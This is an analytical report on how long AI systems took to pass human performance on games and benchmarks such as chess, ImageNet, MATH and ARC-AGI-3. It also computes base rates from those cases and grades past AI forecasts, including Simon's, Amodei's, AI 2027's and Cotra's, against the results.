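Forecasters need to know more than an AI's current performance, because an AI halfway to expert level might reach it next spring or in 30 years. Past cases give some idea of which is more likely, provided that someone has dated the start and finish of each.

### Dating a crossing

AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for AI forecasting, has looked at a handful of tasks to find when a program first attempted each task, when a program first matched a human beginner, and when a program first outperformed the best humans.

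The time chess programs took to pass human performance depends on what counts as beating the best human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates both the first complete chess program and beginner level to 1957, when a program reached about 800 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. It dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human, 2851. That date is approximate because the two ratings come from different pools of players. AI Impacts doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov because winning one short match doesn't show that a program is stronger overall. The crossing therefore took about 49 years, or 40 if Deep Blue's match is the finish.

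The other board games were about as slow. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968, beginner-level play to some time before 1987, and play at the level of the best humans to 2017, so going from beginner to best took more than 30 years. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that draughts took about 38 years, from roughly 1956 to 1994. AI Impacts describes its draughts data as somewhat unreliable, and part of its evidence for beginner-level play is that a demonstration of the program apparently raised IBM's share price.

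AI took about 20 years to go from beating newcomers to beating a top professional at StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, thinks that programs could beat a newcomer as soon as the game came out in 1998. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings. At least a dozen people were probably better than that professional, so 20 years is a minimum for passing the best humans.

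AI crossed the human range much faster at sorting photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) had no existing score for beginners, so it used a test of five AI Impacts staff and friends, who got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AI passed that median in 2012, and in 2015 it passed the better of two trained annotators, who had an error rate of 5.1%. It therefore took three years to cross the human range, after at least 14 years of being worse than an untrained person.

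The last case is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares algorithms with eye specialists, who on average catch 82% of cases (sensitivity) and correctly clear 95% of healthy eyes (specificity). An algorithm from 1996 had a sensitivity of 88.4% and a specificity of 83.5%, so it caught more disease but raised many more false alarms. Google's algorithm matched the specialists in late 2016. Johnson describes the time between the two algorithms as about ten years, but the dates are 20 years apart.

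### From release to parity

Language model benchmarks make it easier to measure how long AI took to pass human performance, because they have a release date and usually a published human score. But that score is often an average or comes from ordinary annotators, so passing it is less demanding.

In June 2016, Stanford researchers released SQuAD, a reading test in which each answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. They reported a human score of 82.3% for exactly matching the expected phrase. Systems from Microsoft and Alibaba passed that score in January 2018, 19 months after the release. On SQuAD's other measure, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, the human score was 91.2%, and AI didn't pass it until the autumn of 2018, more than two years after the release.

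SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks released in May 2019, had a human score of 89.8. Google's T5 model reached 88.9 that October, but closing the remaining 0.9-point gap took another 15 months, until January 2021. Extrapolating from the first five months could have suggested parity by the end of 2019, about a year too early.

The highest human score on MATH, released in March 2021, is an olympiad medallist's 90%. OpenAI's o1 passed it in September 2024, 42 months after the benchmark's release. GPQA appeared in November 2023, and o3 passed the higher of the two expert scores on its Diamond questions 13 months later. OSWorld appeared in April 2024, and AI had passed the students' score on it by March 2026 at the latest, 23 months after release.

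The ARC-AGI puzzles, made by the ARC Prize Foundation and its co-founder François Chollet, provide both a very slow case and a very fast one. In the first version, from 2019, the solver works out the rule that links a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles and that the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. The human scores of 97% and 98% are too rough to show exactly when AI passed people, but AI was clearly still far below them after 24 months.

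The second version came out in March 2025. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model it had verified by December scored 37.6%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition entry scored 91.25% a year later. The human figure is 100% because people solved every puzzle between them, though no single person had to solve them all. AI has probably passed the average participant by now, but after 20 months it has not reached the official 100%.

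### The rapid fall of ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces the puzzles with games that come without instructions. Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

The score measures how efficiently the player learns. For each level, the designers took roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, divided that by the number the AI used, and squared the result. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores (10/20)² = 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a level the AI doesn't finish scores zero.

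When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The next generation did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official setup, as The Decoder reported. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, reports a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

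The adapted setup lets the model keep its reasoning and compress its notes, while the standard setup lets it keep only what it chooses to write down between moves. OpenAI argued for the two extra features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on the standard setup with 81.2%.

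Whether AI matched people in five months or still has not done so after eight depends on which setup counts. The adapted setup seems the better guide to whether AI can do the task, because people remember what they were thinking one move ago and anyone who uses the model can turn these features on. But a forecaster who had bet against AI in March would have grounds to complain. *ARC-AGI-3* said at launch that official scores would be measured without such aids, and ARC Prize decided only in September to report both. Cost is another reason to write the terms down beforehand. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one they completed.

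The scoring rule may exaggerate how abrupt the jump from under 1% to 99.9% was. Squaring pushes the scores of inefficient solutions close to zero, and ARC Prize stops the model once it has used five times the human number of actions. A model could therefore have been getting steadily closer to working out the games while its score barely rose. Still, once a model figures out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

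### Computing the share

The table gives the time from three starting points to the best-documented human level. "First attempt" means the first program in AI Impacts' cases and the release date for benchmarks. "Half" means half the human score. When a model had reached a level before the test existed, the time is measured from that model's release.

| Case | First attempt | Human level passed | Time from first attempt | Time from beginner level | Time from half |
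|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years | 49 years | – |
| Go | 1968 | 2017 | 49 years | 30+ years | – |
| Draughts | 1951 | 1994 | 43 years | 38 years | – |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 or later | 20+ years | 20+ years | – |
| ImageNet | 1998 or earlier | 2015 | 17+ years | 3 years | 4+ years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996 | 2016 | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| SQuAD | June 2016 | January 2018 | **19 months** | – | **under 19 months** |
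| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | January 2021 | **20 months** | – | 27+ months |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | after 2024 | 5+ years | – | – |
| MATH | March 2021 | September 2024 | 42 months | **under 21 months** | **under 21 months** |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | December 2024 | **13 months** | **21 months** | **9 months** |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | March 2026 | **23 months** | – | **14 months** |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | not yet | open | – | open |
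| ARC-AGI-3 (adapted) | March 2026 | September 2026 | **5 months** | – | **under 5 months** |

Bold marks a crossing within 24 months. A dash means the starting point doesn't exist or nobody can date it. Half of a chess rating, for example, is meaningless because the Elo scale's zero is arbitrary. For ImageNet, the beginners are AI Impacts' own testers; for MATH, the doctoral student who scored 40%; and for GPQA, the skilled non-experts who scored 34%. No one has published a beginner's score for retinopathy, but an algorithm so close to the specialists in 1996 must already have outperformed a beginner.

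Whether SuperGLUE counts as a success depends on the starting point. It does if measured from the benchmark's release. But Google's BERT model, which appeared in October 2018, later scored about 70 on it, well over half the human score. AI had therefore reached half the human score at least 27 months before parity, so SuperGLUE counts as a failure when measured from that point.

A benchmark counts as a failure if AI did not pass it within 24 months of its release, even if AI passed it later. ARC-AGI-2 is still less than 24 months old and AI hasn't passed it, so it can't be classified yet. Leaving out such benchmarks while counting equally young ones that AI has passed would overstate the success rate. ARC-AGI-3 would count as a success after five months, while a test released on the same day that AI hadn't passed wouldn't count as a failure until March 2028.

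The simplest remedy is to use only cases whose starting point was at least 24 months ago, currently early December 2024 or earlier. That excludes both recent ARC-AGI versions. It also excludes OSWorld from the "half" count, because AI first passed half the students' score in January 2025.

The remaining samples are so small that using the raw share would make a forecaster far too confident. None of the six cases before 2020 crossed within 24 months of reaching beginner level, but that doesn't mean the chance was zero. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance from k successes in n cases as (k+1)/(n+2) instead of k/n, as though the forecaster had seen one more success and one more failure. For 0 of 6, this gives 1/8, or about 13%. The formula assumes that every rate between 0% and 100% was equally likely before looking at the data.

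Sorting the cases by the date on which the clock started gives:

| Clock starts at | Before 2020 | 2020 or later | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 2 of 9 → 3/11 = 27% | 2 of 3 → 3/5 = 60% | 4 of 12 → 5/14 = 36% |
| Beginner level | 0 of 6 → 1/8 = 13% | 2 of 2 → 3/4 = 75% | 2 of 8 → 3/10 = 30% |
| Half the human score | 1 of 4 → 2/6 = 33% | 2 of 2 → 3/4 = 75% | 3 of 6 → 4/8 = 50% |

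A second method, Kaplan–Meier, can also use the excluded cases, by counting each one for as long as it has been observed. Statisticians use it mostly for patients who leave a medical trial before it ends. Of the five benchmarks released since 2020, AI passed human performance on ARC-AGI-3 first, after 5 months, which left 4/5 of them unpassed. It passed GPQA, one of the remaining four, at 13 months. ARC-AGI-2 is still unpassed at 20 months old, so it leaves the count there. AI passed OSWorld, one of the last two, at 23 months. The share still unpassed at 24 months is 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 30%, so the estimated chance of AI passing human performance by then is 70%. If ARC-AGI-3 is counted as unpassed, as it is on the standard setup, the estimate is 63%.

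These estimates are fragile. With 2 successes in 3 cases, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 19% to 93%. OSWorld beat the deadline by a single month, and had it missed, the 60% estimate would be 40%. MATH counts as a success from beginner level only if the model gets one answer per problem. With 64 answers, the model reached beginner level in mid-2022 and took 26 months to reach the medallist's level. The cases also aren't independent, because OpenAI's o1 and o3, which passed the human scores on MATH and GPQA three months apart, came out of the same advance in reasoning.

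Much of the jump from 27% to 60% also appears to come from a change in what people were measuring. Six of the nine earlier cases come from AI Impacts, which chose long-standing challenges and mostly required AI to match the best people in the world. The other three are modern-style benchmarks, and AI passed two of them, SQuAD and SuperGLUE, within 24 months, which is the same proportion as after 2020. AI has certainly become faster at many things since 2020, but 12 cases are too few to show by how much.

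### How selection distorts the rate

These cases are not a random sample of the tasks people do, and the ways they were selected bias the rate in different directions.

The most important bias in the table is that it includes only tasks someone could score. AI does best where results are quick to check, so the base rate is higher than it would be for tasks in general. This matters most for judgement tasks, which hardly appear in the table.

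Benchmarks that disappear are harder to account for because they disappear for opposite reasons. Developers have little reason to report a test on which every model scores near zero year after year, so it drops out of the charts. A list made from memory, like the one above, therefore contains too many successes. But testers also retire benchmarks that AI has mastered, as Vals AI did with GPQA Diamond, so a list of tests in current use contains too few successes. A better list would follow every benchmark published in a given year.

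Designers also choose how hard a new test is. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the series as measuring the gap that remains between AI and people, so each version has to leave out what AI can already do. This makes the rate lower than it would be across all tasks, because tasks that AI mastered immediately never get onto the list. A commenter on Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) similarly noted that people hold contests only where both sides have a chance, and that nobody races a computer at compiling a spreadsheet. But forecasters usually ask about tasks that AI can't yet do, and for those the rate may well be too high. Designers want their benchmark to be useful soon, so they tend to aim just beyond current models, while a task that nobody selected could be much further out of reach.

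Famous benchmarks also attract work that ordinary tasks don't. ARC-AGI's designers believe that the leading models had trained, deliberately or not, on large numbers of puzzles similar to those in the first two versions, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the series' own numbering of colours while solving a puzzle, though the prompt had not mentioned it. Such training can help AI pass human performance on a benchmark sooner without an equal gain in the underlying skill, and it pushes the rate up.

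University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* says a draughts program's single win in 1962 created the impression that the game was solved, after which researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored draughts for more than 25 years. AI Impacts' figure of 38 years for draughts includes that gap, so it overstates how long the work took. Such neglect makes the old base rates too low for a task on which companies are now spending heavily. Even without those 25 years, though, draughts would have taken about 13 years, so it still counts as a failure to pass human performance within 24 months.

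The upward biases seem to outweigh the downward ones for the usual forecast. The 60% is a reasonable first guess for a new, well-known benchmark with automatic scoring and an average human baseline. If the claim concerns the best humans, or a task that no program can mark, the first guess should be a good deal lower. The table can't be used to estimate how much lower, since it contains no modern case of that kind.

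### Is the human range wide or narrow?

The row for beginner level is relevant to an old dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, argued that the difference in intelligence between an average person and Einstein, which seems enormous to us, is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee. On this view, AI might spend decades below human level and then pass all of humanity almost at once. In Slate Star Codex's illustration, AI reaches the level of an average person on 1 January and Einstein's level on 2 January.

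Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) that chess programs had spent about four decades beating steadily better players, and backgammon programs about two. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains how similar brains could perform so differently. Harmful mutations make brains worse, just as breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse. People could therefore vary a great deal even if a smarter brain were very hard to design, so the similarity of human brains doesn't imply that an engineer could get from the average to the best in one short step.

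Slate Star Codex's author had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, was troubled by Grace's evidence, and tried several ways to reconcile the two. One was that "human level" is often an average of very unequal abilities. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any driver and never gets lost, but it copes badly with ice or an animal in the road, so its overall ability falls somewhere in the human range. This explanation fits present-day AI well, but the blog's author still found it odd that the average fell in that range so often. The commenter's point about contests partly explains this, because people don't compare AI with humans on tasks where it is far better or far worse.

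Grace also suggested why chess might be a poor guide to more general AI. A chess program gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time its hardware doubled in power, whereas her very rough estimate for human brains was 300 points per doubling in size. Going from a beginner's 800 to Kasparov's 2851 at 60 points per doubling takes 34 doublings, or about 51 years if hardware doubles every 18 months, which is close to what happened. At 300 points per doubling, it takes seven doublings, or about ten years. Better programming also improved chess programs, so the match with history is partly luck, but the comparison shows that the time AI takes to cross the human range depends strongly on the method behind it.

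The cases contradict the simple version of each side's argument. In chess and StarCraft, programs reached beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all, then needed decades to reach the top, so nearly all of their progress took place within the human range. On ImageNet, AI spent at least 14 years below the level of an untrained person, then only three getting from there to the level of a trained one. On GPQA, AI took 21 months to get from the level of skilled non-experts to that of specialists. On MATH, it took less than 21 months to get from the level of a doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics to that of an olympiad medallist. AI crossed the human range far faster on these two benchmarks than in chess, but it still took most of two years, whereas Yudkowsky's argument had allowed that the crossing could take as little as a day.

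They also cover only part of the human range. An untrained person would do worse than either group of "beginners", and a top specialist with enough time would do better than the expert averages. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's estimate covers a wider range, with AI reaching the level of average people in late 2022 and forecast to reach that of top performers in October 2027. At that pace, a forecast that AI will surpass the best people within 24 months would usually be too early if AI is only level with the average person, but often about right if it is already near the level of ordinary experts.

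## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been forecasting when AI would reach particular milestones since the 1950s, and many of the forecast dates have now passed. Here, a forecast is "too early" if its date came before the event and "too late" if the event came before its date. A forecast of a benchmark score is also "too late" if the actual score on the target date was higher than predicted.

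### Chess, cars and code

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. The gap is 39 years if the test is when a program's rating passed that of the top human. Simon also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though not everyone would call that result important.

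Forecasts about driverless cars also proved too optimistic, though over a shorter period. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years, or by 2017. Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in June 2025, with a company employee in each car.

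In 2010, the journalists Timothy B. Lee and Ryan Avent made a bet about driverless cars that came due in 2026. Over 16 years, the wording of such a bet matters more than either side's general optimism. Waymo sells driverless rides to the public in several American cities, so anyone who bet that such rides would be available should have won, but anyone who bet that teenagers would no longer need to learn to drive should have lost.

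On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists the 90% forecast as missed. In October 2025, a month after the deadline, Amodei said the 90% figure was already true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Other companies were far behind, and Google had put its share at over 30% in April 2025.

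Amodei did not say whose code his forecast covered. If his later statement is right, the forecast was about a month too early for Anthropic. It was further off for the software industry as a whole, though nobody has a reliable count. The share of code also overstates AI's contribution, because AI writes a lot of routine code that people used to copy or skip, and a count of lines leaves out the work of deciding what to build.

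### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, launched a contest with prizes for forecasting the best scores on four benchmarks. The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 13% by the end of June 2022, but Google's Minerva reached about 50% just before the deadline. Minerva scored lower when it gave only one answer per problem, but that score was still more than twice the forecast.

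The forecasters also expected 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the result was 67.5%. Their forecasts were closer on the other two benchmarks. Scores for recognising actions in videos were about two points above the forecast, and scores for recognising images altered to fool the system were about four points below it.

Three years later, the people in a survey run by the website AI Digest did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 forecasters with the results at the end of 2025:

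| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
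| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to about 72%. The forecasters who answered after the announcement had an advantage because they had much less further improvement to predict.

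The large miss on Cybench, a hacking test, seems to have happened partly because several forecasters wrongly expected developers to avoid publishing high scores, which would attract scrutiny. The revenue miss is harder to explain. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that those who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion even with the correct figure of $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

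Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher now at METR, came third of the 421. Cotra registered answers a week before the o3 announcement and overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, according to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence.

Cotra overestimated scores for 2025 and then underestimated progress in 2026. On 14 January, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Cotra extrapolated from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, at a time when horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Two doublings would give about 19 hours, and Cotra added a few hours because the recent trend might be faster.

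In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Taken literally, this estimate implies 1.3 doublings in the two and a half months between the two models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts for software "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

The measurement is weak evidence for such a large revision, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on what the model could do. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had also built a web browser and a compiler, which Cotra thought would take a person weeks or months. The forecast runs until 31 December, but METR may never be able to score it because its test had too few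 long tasks to measure horizons of this length well.

Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, giving five a probability of about 80% and five about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them in mid-August. Among the five likely tasks, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably make a simple visual novel. Nobody had shown it organising a child's birthday party from start to finish or making a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph of instructions. AI had arguably done only one of the five unlikely tasks, which was to produce a result worthy of a top mathematics journal, and people still doubted that it could write the paper well.

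Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. By a simple count, though, the forecasts look well calibrated. Cotra expected about four of the first five milestones and one of the second five to be reached by December. With four and a half months left, roughly three of the first five and one of the second five had been reached.

### AI 2027, item by item

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years. In it, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research until the systems surpass people at everything during 2027. The scenario contains many dated numbers, so both critics and supporters have been able to check it.

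| Prediction | Due | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% on OSWorld | August 2025 | 60% in early August, 72.6% by year-end | Slightly too early |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | August 2025 | 74.5%, then 80.9% by year-end | Too early |
| $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 | Four months too early |
| $18 billion annualised revenue | End of 2025 | OpenAI, about $20 billion | Slightly too late |
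| Leader 3–9 months ahead of rivals | Late 2025 | 0–2 months | Wrong |
| China merges its AI companies' research | Mid-2026 | No sign of it | Too early or wrong |
| Best Chinese models six months behind | Mid-2026 | About seven months | Right |
| Leading company secure against criminal gangs | Mid-2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI were not | Too early |
| $38 billion annualised revenue | September 2026 | Anthropic, about $65 billion | Too late |
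| AI almost as good as the best hackers | Early 2027 | Thousands of unknown software flaws found by April 2026 | Probably too late |

People can disagree about whether a benchmark forecast came true even when it gives a specific number. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) argued in the summer of 2025 that agents were behind the scenario's schedule. One of the scenario's writers mostly agreed, but explained that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* includes a comment that puts the best OSWorld score at 60% on 4 August. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) used a revised version of OSWorld and concluded that the August predictions had come true in September. That is fair for OSWorld, but the best SWE-bench score was still four points short of the predicted 85% at the end of the year.

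To combine the items, the group expresses each as a pace, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months. The actual rise took about six months, a pace of roughly a third.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what AI 2027 had predicted. That figure is an average across categories such as revenue and benchmarks. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power and were mostly on schedule. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in the group's central model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown on its published graph, which contained an error.

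In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. By then it had removed the expired forecasts, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the old and new estimates cover different sets of predictions.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmarks and data centres. The scenario depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and by the group's own figures that speed-up was only 17% of what it had predicted. The objection was a good one, because a scenario about self-accelerating research could be wrong even if all its revenue figures were right.

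By November the same measure supported the opposite conclusion. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. The estimate covers only one company, and METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Yet three months earlier, even in the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' models, the chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7-fold had been less than 4%.

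The group moved its dates later in 2025, as events fell behind the scenario, and then earlier during much of 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Correcting a forecast for its errors in 2025 would have made it less accurate in 2026.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, group by group

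In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most over the 18 months before October. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

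Much of Todd's evidence comes from LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which Todd joined in August 2025. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast. AI scored 53% a year before the deadline. Most of the panel expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached that in April.

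Todd gives two reasons for the underestimates. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new. Todd also misjudged how low scores grow, because a steady trend tends to multiply a low score rather than add a fixed number of points. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period, the same trend would later take it from 10% to 20%, but Todd was inclined to add two points and expect 12%.

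The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd dates the first AI solution to a Millennium problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, to September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the survey's median. In November, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, with Claude models. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

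Some people expected AI to advance sooner than it did. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this forecast as false. But one failure can't show that a 60% forecast was wrong, because two in five such forecasts should fail. AI reached the milestone about nine months after McLau's deadline, so scoring forecasts only as right or wrong makes McLau look worse than a researcher who was off by decades.

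Todd's verdict on company leaders fits Amodei's forecast about code if that forecast is judged by Anthropic's own practice, but it fits Musk's forecasts less well. In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Even today's models do not clearly meet that standard, since they are far better than people at mathematics but often clumsy at office work. Tripling the time in Musk's robotaxi forecast would also have given a date that was much too early.

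### How the choice of forecasts changes the verdict

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The four failures were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Musk's about superhuman intelligence and one by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The 20% success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because the site deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, and dramatic predictions attract attention.

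The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, provides a fairer sample because it publishes around ten predictions every year and grades all of them the next year. Of the 69 predictions made since 2018, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. This score is hard to judge because anyone can reach 90% by making safe predictions.

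The score for an unfinished forecast also depends on how its unresolved predictions are counted. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, followed 53 of the scenario's predictions and in April 2026 rated 14 as confirmed, three as ahead, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. It reports that 51% were confirmed, ahead or on track. If the emerging and not yet testable predictions are left out, that share rises to 87% (27 of 31). If only predictions rated confirmed or ahead count as successes, it is 32% (17 of 53).

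Vague wording also gives graders room to choose a verdict. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, judges ambiguous claims by what a careful reader would have understood at the time, and acknowledges that its one "Wrong" verdict depends on this choice. It also gives an "on track" rating to the claim that models would outpace college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, based partly on a score of about 83% on a benchmark of professional tasks. That score is much better evidence about test performance than about what happens in offices.

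Even careful forecasters tend to choose questions that favour AI. Cotra notes that the ten tasks were picked partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier for AI. Todd's 18-month period began after progress had sped up, so anyone who extended the older, slower trend was bound to look too cautious. In a review ending in 2025, the AI 2027 group would have looked too bullish, and the group itself thought so.

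### The record by kind of claim

The table of main forecasts mixes famous predictions with surveys and contests, so the share that erred in each direction means little. Comparing the kinds of claim is more informative.

| Forecaster | Made | Claim | Deadline | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue won in 1997 | 30 years too early |
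| Brin | 2012 | Public can ride in driverless cars | 2017 | Waymo, October 2020 | Three years too early |
| Musk | 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | First service in 2025 | At least five years too early |
| Steinhardt's contest | 2021 | 13% on MATH | June 2022 | 50% | Too late |
| Steinhardt's contest | 2021 | 57% on MMLU | June 2022 | 67.5% | Too late |
| AI Digest survey | 2024–25 | 40% on FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 40.7% | About right |
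| AI Digest survey | 2024–25 | $16 billion in revenue | End of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too late |
| AI researchers | 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium ones | 2054 | 2026 | 28 years too late |
| Altman | 2025 | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | AI Forecast Ledger: missed | Too early |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Anthropic, October 2025; industry unknown | Too early |
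| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | August 2025 | 74.5% | Too early |
| Todd | August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath | End of 2026 | 94% by September | Too late |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 24-hour time horizon | End of 2026 | About 12 hours in February | Probably too late |

AI systems have tended to reach benchmark scores sooner than groups of forecasters expected. Steinhardt's contest, the AI Digest survey and the LEAP panel provide 12 group forecasts of scores or time horizons. Seven were clearly too low, three were close, and two, on altered images and SWE-bench, were too high. If the nine clear errors had been equally likely to fall in either direction, at least seven would have been too low about 9% of the time. The evidence that forecasts run low is weaker than that figure suggests, because the same improvement in reasoning raised several scores at once, so the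 errors weren't independent.

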